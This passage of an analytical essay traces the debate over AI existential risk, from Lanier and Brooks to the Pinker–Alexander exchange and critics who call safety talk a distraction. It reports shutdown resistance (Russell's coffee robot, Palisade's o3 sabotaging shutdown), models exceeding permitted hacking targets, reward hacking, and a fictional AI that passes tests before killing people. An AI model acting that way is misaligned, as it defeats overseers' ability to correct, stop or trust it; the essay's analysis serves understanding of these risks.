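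The Edge conversation had begun that November with *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014). He complained that people had added a religious story about the creation of superior beings to a useful set of techniques. He thought the story did practical harm. Translation programs depend on examples that companies collect every day from the work of millions of human translators without paying them, and presenting the program as an independent mind hides the translators' contribution.

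Lanier also imagined that somebody had found a cheap way to print small drones that kill people. He argued that it would make little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI system sent them out, because the drones would do the killing and society would have to control them. MIRI replied that this was like saying humans rule the planet because of their muscles rather than their intelligence. Lanier's complaint about the translators does not depend on whether AI is dangerous, and creative workers now make it too. His argument about drones is weaker because it assumes the weapon is fixed, whereas an intelligent adversary that loses one weapon can look for another.

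Several people who responded to Lanier on Edge attacked arguments Bostrom had not made. The physicist Lee Smolin thought the worry rested on Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip. MIRI answered that Bostrom and many of its own staff expected human-level AI later than leading AI scientists did. They wanted to start work on safety early because they thought the problem might take decades to solve. The writer Kevin Kelly asked what an AI would gain by making itself unalterable. On Bostrom's account, it would gain a better chance of achieving its present goals, since nobody could replace them. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose objections were more developed, thought people were projecting male ambition onto machines.

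Searle, reviewing Bostrom's book that autumn, argued that a computer has no consciousness and therefore no real motives, so it could not rise up against anyone. This extends his Chinese room argument to a question it cannot settle, since a chess program can win without, on Searle's view, having any real desire to win. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) described the whole exchange as reflecting people's associations with the word "AI". People who thought of films saw mad scientists, while people who worked on edge-detection algorithms saw naive technophobes.

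Brooks belonged to the second group. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He wrote that deep learning could pick out pictures of cats but could not tell that a cat is more like a dog than a salamander, and that it gave a machine no intentions. The Roomba, his former company's robot vacuum cleaner, circles a dirty patch until it no longer detects the sound of dirt, but it has no concept of people or houses. He argued that a machine would need intentions, dexterity and a deep understanding of people to be successfully malevolent, and that each was a very long way off.

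Brooks also cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts and non-experts alike tended to name a date 15 to 25 years ahead. He took this to show that nobody knows when it will arrive, which undercuts his own claim that it would take centuries. His argument about understanding is also weaker now, since language models can explain how cats resemble dogs. And an AI system can cause trouble without malice, as OpenAI found when a model went beyond its permitted targets in hacking exercises.

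### Mars, airbags and the seven deadly sins

In 2015 Andrew Ng, a former member of the AAAI panel who was by then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, made the most quoted remark of the period. He said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey hostile to such objections, summarises the argument behind the joke as the view that the future is too uncertain for anyone to study these dangers usefully, so researchers should work on immediate and better-defined problems. The survey also quotes a reply that nobody is trying to send billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are spending heavily on more capable AI, and that a closer parallel would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

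The reply addresses the suggestion that the problem is imaginary, but not the objection that nobody can work on it yet. The computer scientist Michael Littman put that objection better than Ng had when he compared designing safeguards for AGI to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that safety researchers have published a great many papers, but that is little evidence that the papers will be useful. A better answer is that some control problems already appear in existing systems, where researchers can experiment on them.

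Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, objected that every doomsday scenario depends on a long series of conditions, and that the catastrophe is prevented if any one of them fails. But ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance given the ones before it, still have about a 35 per cent chance of all occurring. Yampolskiy (2021) also argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* that there are many possible routes to a dangerous AI, so blocking one leaves the others open.

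Brooks made a fuller case in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017). He argued that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, and that they expect exponential growth to continue for ever. He gave the example of the $400 iPod, whose storage grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. At that pace it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but growth stopped once an iPod could hold any reasonable music collection. He considered the success of deep learning "an isolated event" that had taken 30 years and gave no reason to expect another soon.

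People also misjudge what a machine can do by treating it as a person. Someone who can tell that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee usually also knows whether a Frisbee is edible, but the image-labelling programs of 2017 could only label the photograph. Brooks, like Mitchell after him, blamed this partly on words such as "learning", which covers everything from using chopsticks to finding one's way around a city. He added that people expect new inventions to spread much faster than they do. Car factories, for example, were still hiring technicians for a type of controller introduced in 1968.

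His other two arguments concerned AGI directly. Brooks wrote that Isaac Newton, shown an iPhone, would have had no idea of its limits and might have wondered whether it could turn lead into gold. He argued that people who fear AGI are in the same position. Because nobody knows how to build it, they can credit it with unlimited power and nobody can prove them wrong. He also accused them of thinking like Hollywood screenwriters, who put one new machine into an otherwise unchanged world. He expected "really grumpy" machines, and then belligerent ones, to appear long before any evil superintelligence, which would give people time to adapt.

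Deep learning was not an isolated event, and any current chatbot can answer the Frisbee questions. Brooks was right that old machinery stays in use, but software spread far faster than he led readers to expect. His warning about magic is sound, but it also applies to reassurance, because if the properties of AGI are completely unknown, nobody can know that it will be harmless. He was also right that weaker systems would misbehave first. Whether they give enough warning depends on how quickly the stronger ones follow and how similar their faults are.

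### How the field gained entry

Russell had replied to Brooks and the others on Edge in 2014. He recalled that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting usable energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell used the story to show that an expert who says "never" can turn out to be wrong within hours, not to prove anything about AI. He also wanted to show that a convincing argument for a small chance of disaster was enough to justify work on preventing it.

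Russell then restated the danger in the ordinary language of his field. An AI system chooses actions to maximise some quantity that its designers specify. If their objective omits some of the variables that affect the outcome, the system will often push those variables to extreme values. Suppose a robot has ten hours to divide between cleaning and taking care not to break anything, and its score counts only the area cleaned. It will spend all ten hours cleaning. This is the correct choice given its score, and a more capable robot would make it too. Russell concluded that the field should change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence aligned with human values, and treat this as part of AI, much as containment is part of research on nuclear fusion.

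In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, brought AI researchers and people worried about AI together in Puerto Rico. An open letter from the meeting called for research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and thousands of people signed it. The letter was mild enough for researchers to support without predicting any catastrophe. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants, so academics could now apply for money to study the subject.

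*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set out problems that machine learning researchers could start on. It dealt with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and used a cleaning robot as its example. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes, a fault now known as reward hacking. It might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or apply habits learned in an office to a factory floor where they are dangerous. The last problem was how to supervise the robot when people can check only a little of its work. Amodei and his colleagues proposed experiments on each problem. They thought this work did not require talk of superintelligence, which could make the discussion less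 precise. Researchers could test such faults in small simulated worlds, a practical answer to Littman's complaint about airbags.

Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016 and published *Human Compatible* for general readers in 2019. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) argued that the book was valuable partly as an "artifact", proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing about. Bostrom's book had served that purpose earlier, but he was a philosopher, whereas Russell had co-written the textbook many AI researchers learned from.

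### The Stanford reports

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Horvitz helped to start in 2014 as a successor to the AAAI panel, shows how mainstream opinion moved. According to its website, a new group of experts answers the same questions every five years. Peter Stone, who led the first report, and Sheila McIlraith, who now chairs the standing committee, both sat on the AAAI panel.

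The 2016 report found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It said that nobody had built machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own, or was likely to do so soon. The 2021 report, led by Littman, called it urgent to think about the downsides of AI, but it stressed dangers that were already visible, such as disinformation, discrimination and too much faith in automated decisions. Both groups may have been right about the near future while saying little about what would happen if progress accelerated.

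The third AI100 report appeared in November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists among the report's main conclusions that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". In 2009 Horvitz and Selman had associated fears of losing control with novels and films. The group that wrote the 2026 report also admitted that even five years earlier few people had predicted where AI would be. It kept the concerns of 2021, and in the same conclusion it called for more attention to existing ethical problems.

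### Why opinion moved

New arguments explain little of the change. The mathematician I. J. Good had described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and the AAAI panel rejected the idea after reviewing earlier writing on it. Bostrom made the case more carefully and at greater length, but its main steps had already been published.

About five years after the panel, Selman gave his own explanation in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk. He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, chiefly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades developing methods of planning and reasoning on the assumption that someone would eventually supply the perception, and now someone had. He also mentioned deep learning, which few had predicted, and unprecedented investment by companies such as Google and Facebook, but no argument about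 goals or control. He listed as still unknown whether a program could tell what was made of Styrofoam in the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam," which language models can now do easily.

Selman gives only one account, but he had co-chaired the sceptical panel, and the order of events supports him. The arguments were available in 2009 and persuaded few AI researchers, though Russell is an important exception. Once progress had made the subject seem less remote, recasting it as machine learning mattered a great deal, because researchers could then publish on safety in their usual journals and conferences. This was needed because there was no consensus on what to do about human-level AI, according to Selman's slides, which suggest that researchers could more easily agree to build safeguards into their systems.

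Financial interests also contributed to the scepticism. Yampolskiy argues that AI researchers have a conflict of interest because their careers depend on AI developing without restriction. He reports that some senior researchers worried that a paper on deliberately malicious AI might hurt the field's funding. Safety researchers are open to the same suspicion, since their grants depend on there being a danger.

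Researchers could study reward hacking without believing that AI might destroy humanity, so the growing number of safety papers does not measure how many academics accepted that possibility. In 2016 Etzioni, who had written about AI safety early in his career, used a poll of fellow AI researchers to argue that superintelligence was not a near-term concern. In 2021 Yampolskiy could still compile a long list of names that critics had called the idea of AI risk or its supporters, including "crypto-religious", "technopanic" and "AI weenies".

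## Steven Pinker's case against superintelligence and the replies to it

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has argued against fears of superintelligence for longer than any other well-known cognitive scientist. In 2014 he objected on Edge that people were projecting male ambition onto machines. He set out his case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), in a chapter on threats to civilisation that he thought people exaggerated. He defended it against Scott Aaronson in 2022 and against Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, in 2026.

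The 2026 dispute began in September, when Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), saying that formal debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He apologised for any offence but still called most stories of AI destroying humanity preposterous. Alexander replied on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), which addressed Pinker's arguments and his record as a forecaster. Pinker responded on 23 November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026).

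Pinker's view of intelligence resembles his view of language. In 1988 he and the linguist Alan Prince criticised a neural network that Rumelhart and McClelland had trained to produce the past tense of English verbs. Pinker holds that people make "walked" with a rule but retrieve "went" from memory, so even the past tense needs two mechanisms. In *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), a blogger at New Savanna sympathised with Pinker because someone who has spent years working out how the mind handles verbs is likely to distrust any talk of intelligence that leaves out how it works.

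### Whether intelligence is one quantity

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker complained that people who fear superintelligence think of intelligence as a magic potion, which animals have a little of, people have more of, and a future AI will have even more of. They reason that because people have used their intelligence to dominate animals, a more intelligent AI will dominate people. Pinker thought this made as much sense as worrying that jet planes, which already fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and carry off cattle.

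Pinker proposed that intelligence is a collection of "gadgets", each with the knowledge needed to pursue certain goals in one area of life. People have gadgets for finding food, making friends and bringing up children. A computer might recognise faces as people do and simulate the climate, which no person can do, but be unable to charm a mate. On this view, it makes little sense to ask when AI will exceed human intelligence, because it will be ahead on some problems and behind on others. Chollet, by contrast, thinks a system's intelligence can be measured by how efficiently it learns new skills.

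Pinker developed the argument in June 2022, in an exchange that Aaronson published as *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. The exchange grew out of emails about GPT-3 among a group that included Marcus, Hofstadter and Alexander. Aaronson recalls that the model's blunders impressed Pinker and the other sceptics more than its abilities did, and that he and Alexander had the opposite reaction. Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball tactic that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and a change in the rules can also make it stupid. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.

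In a second round that July, he compared "superintelligence" with "superpower". No single kind of physiology produces flight, X-ray vision and great strength together, he argued, even though anyone can imagine Superman and would recognise him on sight. Engineers have built a different kind of machine for each of these abilities, and Pinker expected AI to develop in the same way.

Alexander's reply draws on intelligence testing. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with the general factor, *g*. Alexander points out that researchers have found something similar in rats. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland compared reports of five kinds of behaviour, including tool use and deception, in 62 primate species, and found that species that scored high on one tended to score high on the rest. Alexander also cites work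 by Evan MacLean and colleagues that extends to birds, but it is weaker support because it tested self-control rather than a broad range of abilities. He finds the same pattern in AI, where the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

Pinker had already accepted in 2022 that *g* is real. He compared it to horsepower, which is a useful measure of a car but doesn't explain how the car moves. The distinction is fair, and a general factor is also compatible with large gaps in ability. Suppose three AI models score 20, 50 and 90 on translation, 30, 60 and 95 on forecasting, and 5, 6 and 8 on counting the regions in a picture. The models rank in the same order on every test, so a general factor would describe their differences very well, yet all three are bad at counting regions. Alexander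 is right that abilities tend to rise together, but as Pinker says, this doesn't guarantee competence at everything.

But Alexander's main argument doesn't need a general factor. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will overtake people. He accepts that progress will eventually level off but sees no reason for it to do so just below the human level. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) support him with the example of Go in *The Problem*, an introduction to the dangers of AI first published by MIRI. In about a year, programs went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing a match to the strongest.

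Pinker can still ask what the machine is smarter at, but the answer matters less to the danger than he suggests, because a system could be dangerous without having every human ability. One that was far better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers could do great harm even if it was very bad at counting regions or charming a mate.

### Pinker's forecasts

Alexander accused Pinker of thinking, at each stage of AI's progress, that it was unlikely to become more intelligent than it already was. Alexander dated the first such forecast to 2019, when GPT-2 was OpenAI's latest language model. If Pinker meant that progress would stop with GPT-2, he was plainly wrong, since that model could do very little that people would now find useful.

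The second comes from the 2022 exchange. Marcus had found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could fail at questions such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and he reports that Pinker guessed they would not. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could answer the trophy question easily.

The third is from an interview with the *Harvard Gazette* in February 2023. Pinker had told ChatGPT that a woman called Mabel was alive at nine in the morning and at five in the afternoon, and asked whether she was alive at noon. It answered that it had no information about noon. Pinker took this as a sign that it did not grasp basic facts, such as that dead people stay dead, and he doubted that it would "improve exponentially". Current models get such questions right. Whether they have improved exponentially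 depends on the measure, since a test score cannot rise past 100 per cent. But METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that the length of software task a leading model could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That is exponential growth, and it multiplies the length by about 35 over three years.

Alexander's summary is still a little unfair. Pinker wrote in 2022 that he expected "better and better gadgets", so he did not think progress would stop. He also said that a machine might match or exceed people while working quite differently from them, just as aeroplanes work differently from birds. In the *Gazette* interview he predicted that devices would probably always exceed people at some challenges and not at others. That has been true so far, as the visual tests described earlier show, but it is a much safer prediction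 than the one about exponential improvement.

The failed forecasts most weaken the claim that intelligence is a set of separate gadgets. If each ability needs its own mechanism, engineers should have had to add arithmetic, common sense and programming one at a time. Instead, all three improved as developers trained larger models on more data, though later training on particular skills also helped. Pinker could answer, perhaps correctly, that the network developed separate mechanisms during training. But if general training produces these mechanisms, their separateness is no longer a reason to expect slow or narrow progress.

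His arguments about what a superintelligent machine would want survive the failed forecasts, because they begin by supposing that such a machine exists.

### Learning about the world takes time

Pinker also argued in 2018 that no machine could become all-knowing by thinking faster. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a demon that could calculate the whole future because it knew the position and momentum of every particle in the universe. Pinker argued that real thinkers have to learn about one subject at a time, by proposing explanations and testing them, and that even reading the whole internet would not be enough, since it contains only a finite amount of information. He repeated the point in a letter of September 2026, writing that knowledge of the world is "attainable only by observation and experimentation".

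This is a serious objection to predictions of very sudden change. Suppose that developing a medicine takes ten years, four spent on analysis and design and six on trials with patients. A machine that did the analysis and design instantly would cut the total to six years, which is less than twice as fast. It might save more time by choosing a more promising medicine or running several trials at once, but it couldn't quickly learn the effects of taking a drug for five years.

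The objection is much weaker where a computer can do the testing. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program, started with no knowledge of Go beyond the rules and played against itself. After three days it could beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It learned by experiment, as Pinker requires, but it could play millions of games in those three days. Mathematics is similar, because a computer can check a proof without data from the outside world. Programming comes close, and so does some AI research, though training a large model is still slow and expensive.

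In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes views common among people who work on AI safety. They think that within a few years AI will do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence might then compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Williams observes that each claim combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. Pinker's argument about experiments is a good reason to doubt that a century of progress could fit into a decade, especially in medicine and manufacturing, but it gives little reason to doubt where AI is heading.

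It also sets the standard for a dangerous machine too high. Alexander quotes Pinker describing the superintelligence of the doom scenarios as "perfect omniscience", but a machine could be dangerous without knowing everything, as long as it knew enough more than the people trying to stop it.

### Why a machine might resist being switched off

Pinker's best-known argument concerns motives. He wrote in *Enlightenment Now* that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, which is different from wanting something. People often want power because they evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. Engineers design AI systems, so he saw no reason for those systems to have the same ambition. He added that women are a highly advanced form of intelligence that evolved without a drive to conquer.

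Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made nearly the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, September 2019). They argued that intelligence does not create a drive for domination any more than horns do, and that AI had no reason to develop a survival instinct because it never had to fight for survival.

The standard reply is instrumental convergence, Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to acquire resources, improve itself and protect its goals. These aims are instrumental because the machine values them only as means to something else. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) explain that staying in operation is another such aim, since an agent that no longer exists can't achieve anything. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had described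 such tendencies in 2008.

On this account the machine needs no ambition. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose the robot scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it fails, and there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.95. If it can disable the switch before setting out and loses only 0.01 for the delay, its expected score rises to 0.99. It therefore disables the switch, even though it doesn't hate anyone or fear death and nobody gave it a survival instinct. It would leave the switch alone only if disabling it lowered the score by more than 0.05. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation.

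LeCun did not dispute the arithmetic, but answered that designers would have to be rather incompetent to leave themselves no way to add terms to the robot's objective when it misbehaved. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 for tampering with the switch would reduce the score for disabling it to 0.89, and the robot would leave the switch alone. He said societies do something similar when they use education and laws to shape what people want. He also thought that a second machine, designed only to stop the first, would always win if the two had similar computing power. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun the year before, pressed him to respond to Russell's point.

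LeCun's answer works well for a robot whose designers can watch it, find the fault and correct it, but less well for a machine that can find ways around their corrections that they haven't thought of. A robot with a penalty for touching the switch might instead keep its owner away from it by locking the kitchen door or sending them on an errand. A sufficiently capable machine would also have the same reason to prevent a change to its objective as to prevent anyone from switching it off.

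Russell's own solution, in *Human Compatible*, is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose the coffee robot's goal is to benefit its owner. It assigns an 80 per cent probability to the coffee being worth 10 to her, and a 20 per cent probability to it making her ill, which counts as −30. If it delivers the coffee whatever she does, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2. If it lets her switch it off, and she knows which case is true, she will stop it only when the coffee would make her ill, so the expected benefit is 0.8 × 10, or 8. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working. This reason disappears if the robot assigns no probability to being wrong about what benefits her. Developers also don't yet have a reliable way to give language models goals of this kind.

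Many of Pinker's critics think he has missed the argument. One reader, commenting on the 2022 exchange at the Alignment Forum, was "surprised and saddened" that a writer he admired had debated the subject for years without showing familiarity with instrumental convergence. Another took Pinker's remark about a tool developing "an alpha-male lust for domination" as a sign that he had not understood the other side. The complaint is largely fair. Pinker has a good answer to the claim that intelligence naturally brings a craving for power, but Russell's robot example doesn't rely on that claim.

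Other critics have attacked instrumental convergence itself. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what an agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, keep more options open and, as Bostrom had predicted, preserve its own desires. He did not find the other tendencies on Bostrom's list, and concluded that his results give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. Arepo (2026), a self-described non-expert, goes further in the post *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*. He argues that people have defined the idea too loosely for it to predict much, and that similar general predictions made before anyone had evidence have mostly failed.

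Experiments have started to provide some evidence. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave OpenAI's o3 a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. In 79 of 100 runs the model sabotaged the shutdown program and kept working. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it failed to do so in only 7 of 100 runs. The experiment resembles Russell's example because the model had a task to finish and the shutdown was in its way. It also gives LeCun some support, because one extra instruction removed most of the problem, although a 7% failure rate would still be far too high for a system that controlled anything important.

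### Understanding a goal and sharing it

Pinker made a separate argument about machines that do harm by taking their instructions too literally. In one story, engineers tell an AI to maintain the water level behind a dam, and it floods a town. In another, made famous by Bostrom, a machine told to make paper clips turns everything into paper clips, including people. Pinker called these stories self-refuting because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. They also require a machine that can work out how to rearrange matter but can't work out what its makers meant. He argued that intelligence includes interpreting requests in context and balancing conflicting goals, so a machine that couldn't do this would not be intelligent enough to be a threat. In his 2026 letter, he still gave the paper-clip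 machine as the leading example of a preposterous scenario.

Language models are good at working out what people mean. Pinker was right on this point, which many people doubted in 2018. A model given the instruction about the dam would almost certainly interpret it as ruling out drowning anybody. Russell often uses the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that he couldn't eat. A current chatbot would have identified that problem from the wish itself.

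But a machine may understand what people meant without having the goal of doing it. Bostrom made this reply before Pinker's book appeared. A machine with the goal of making people happy might realise that its methods would horrify its programmers and carry on, because their approval was not its goal. Similarly, a student who cheats in an exam usually knows what the exam is for. The OpenAI models that attacked targets outside a hacking exercise are a minor example, if they understood the limits they were ignoring.

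Pinker's two arguments about goals are also hard to reconcile. He argues that goals are separate from intelligence, so a very intelligent machine need not want power. He also argues that a very intelligent machine would do what its makers intended. But if goals are separate from intelligence, then intelligence guarantees neither good intentions nor bad ones. He needs a further reason to think that developers will succeed in giving machines the right goals.

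He does offer one, which is that engineers test what they build. He quoted Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because that is what building bridges means. But Russell was describing how AI research ought to be, and he has spent much of his career since 2014 arguing that it is not yet like that. A bridge also behaves the same whether or not inspectors are present. In "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 that Alexander co-wrote, a superintelligent AI behaves well until its developers believe they have solved the alignment problem. It helps to cure most diseases and end poverty, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker opened his November 2026 essay with this story as an example of how far-fetched such fears are. The story is fiction, but it raises a problem for his argument about testing, since a machine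 that knew about the tests could pass them without having the goals its makers wanted.

### The odds of extinction, and what to do about AI

Pinker has long objected to how his opponents reason as well as to their conclusions. In remarks quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he called discussions of the threat "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and the history of technology. He said people who worry about it begin with a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another. In 2026 he extended this criticism to their probability estimates. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker notes that this is higher than the odds betting markets gave Marco Rubio of becoming the next Republican presidential candidate. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins,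 2026), a satirical review of the exchange written in Rand's voice, reports that he calls such estimates "moods with decimal points".

The phrase is fair insofar as nobody can calculate the chance of human extinction from past cases, but that doesn't mean the chance is small. Anyone who decides that AI needs no special precautions is also relying on an estimate, even if unstated, and a one-in-a-hundred chance would justify a good deal of work on prevention.

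Pinker also thinks that talking about doom does harm. *Enlightenment Now* cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the future looked so grim that they should focus on looking after themselves and those they loved. He feared that constant warnings would lead people to give up on problems they could solve. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* objected that "drumbeat of doom", his phrase for these warnings, was misleading. The survey links pessimism with resignation but doesn't show that warnings cause the resignation. People who study dangers in order to prevent them have evidently not given up.

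The two sides have always been closer on practical questions than the tone of their debate suggests. A 2018 blog post, *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, argued that most AI safety researchers shared Pinker's belief in progress, expected AI to bring more of it, wanted to reduce a small chance of disaster, and also disliked exaggerated warnings. Since then, some of them have issued much more urgent warnings, and Pinker has moved a little towards their position. In 2018 he expected ordinary engineering to make AI safe, as it had other technologies. The subtitle of his 2026 letter includes the words "the dangers of AI are real", and in a later essay he distinguishes AI safety, which he supports, from AI doom. Robbins reports that he now proposes several safeguards, including making companies liable for the harm their systems cause.

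According to Robbins, Pinker and Alexander both think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. They do agree on this, but they want different rules. Making companies pay for the damage they cause makes sense if disasters are limited and survivors can sue. Alexander, who fears a disaster with no survivors, also wants limits on computing power. Pinker is reassured that AI depends on people for chips and electricity, whereas Alexander expects people to hand over control of such things voluntarily. If alignment research fails, Alexander sees no safe alternative to a permanent ban on machines more intelligent than people.

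## The charge that AI safety distracts from present harms

Pinker and Alexander disagree about whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous. Other critics think that question already gets too much attention. They object to the priorities and funders of AI safety research, and they could be right whether or not anyone ever builds AGI.

These critics became widely known in the spring of 2023. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute, which had held the Puerto Rico meeting in 2015, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people, including Musk and Bengio, signed it in the first few days, and the total later passed 30,000. The letter cited the paper on stochastic parrots, whose authors were displeased. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, complained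 in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters, who included the Musk Foundation.

On 31 March she and three co-authors replied in full with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), which named three harms they said the letter had passed over. Companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data on a huge scale to make products that enriched a few owners. Synthetic text and images were spreading prejudice and making information harder to trust. Power was becoming concentrated in a few hands, which made existing inequalities worse. The four wanted a say for the people affected, such as artists whose work had gone into the models and workers traumatised by filtering the models' output. They called for laws that would make companies disclose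 their training data and hold them accountable for what their products do.

They also disliked the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds", which they thought leads people to trust the software too much and to blame it for decisions its makers took. Their objection follows from their view that the models do not understand anything, but the three harms would be just as real if the models did understand.

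Gebru and colleagues exaggerated when they wrote that the letter addressed none of these harms. They agreed with its proposal to mark synthetic media so that people can recognise it, and with its statement that unelected technology leaders should not decide such matters. But they were right that it ignored the workers and the artists.

Two months later, a one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to Goudarzi (2023), more than 350 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Once the companies' own leaders were giving the warning, critics began to question motives as well as priorities. They make several separate complaints, which often appear together. One is that attention to extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Others are that AI safety research grew from a narrow ideology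 and depends on a few donors, that nobody can test its claims, and that its warnings serve the companies that issue them.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Legislators have limited time and funders have limited money, so spending either on hypothetical disasters leaves less for present harms. Dennett and Nordmann had made this point about attention, and Melanie Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that existential threats take the focus from "things that are really important right now". A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 added that doomsday stories encourage countries to race each other and let a narrow group of executives dominate the discussion. AlgorithmWatch, a group critical of long-term risk narratives, points out that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety research.

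The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five news headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read five about present harms such as bias, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single style so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

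The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

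One result did fit the critics' charge. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four will look significant by chance even if there are no real effects. After they corrected for this, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In the larger third experiment, people who had read about extinction gave slightly higher ratings instead, a difference well within the range of chance.

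This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the original complaint, which was mainly about legislators, regulators and funders. A legislator can care about two problems equally and still have time for a hearing on only one. Reading five headlines once is also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

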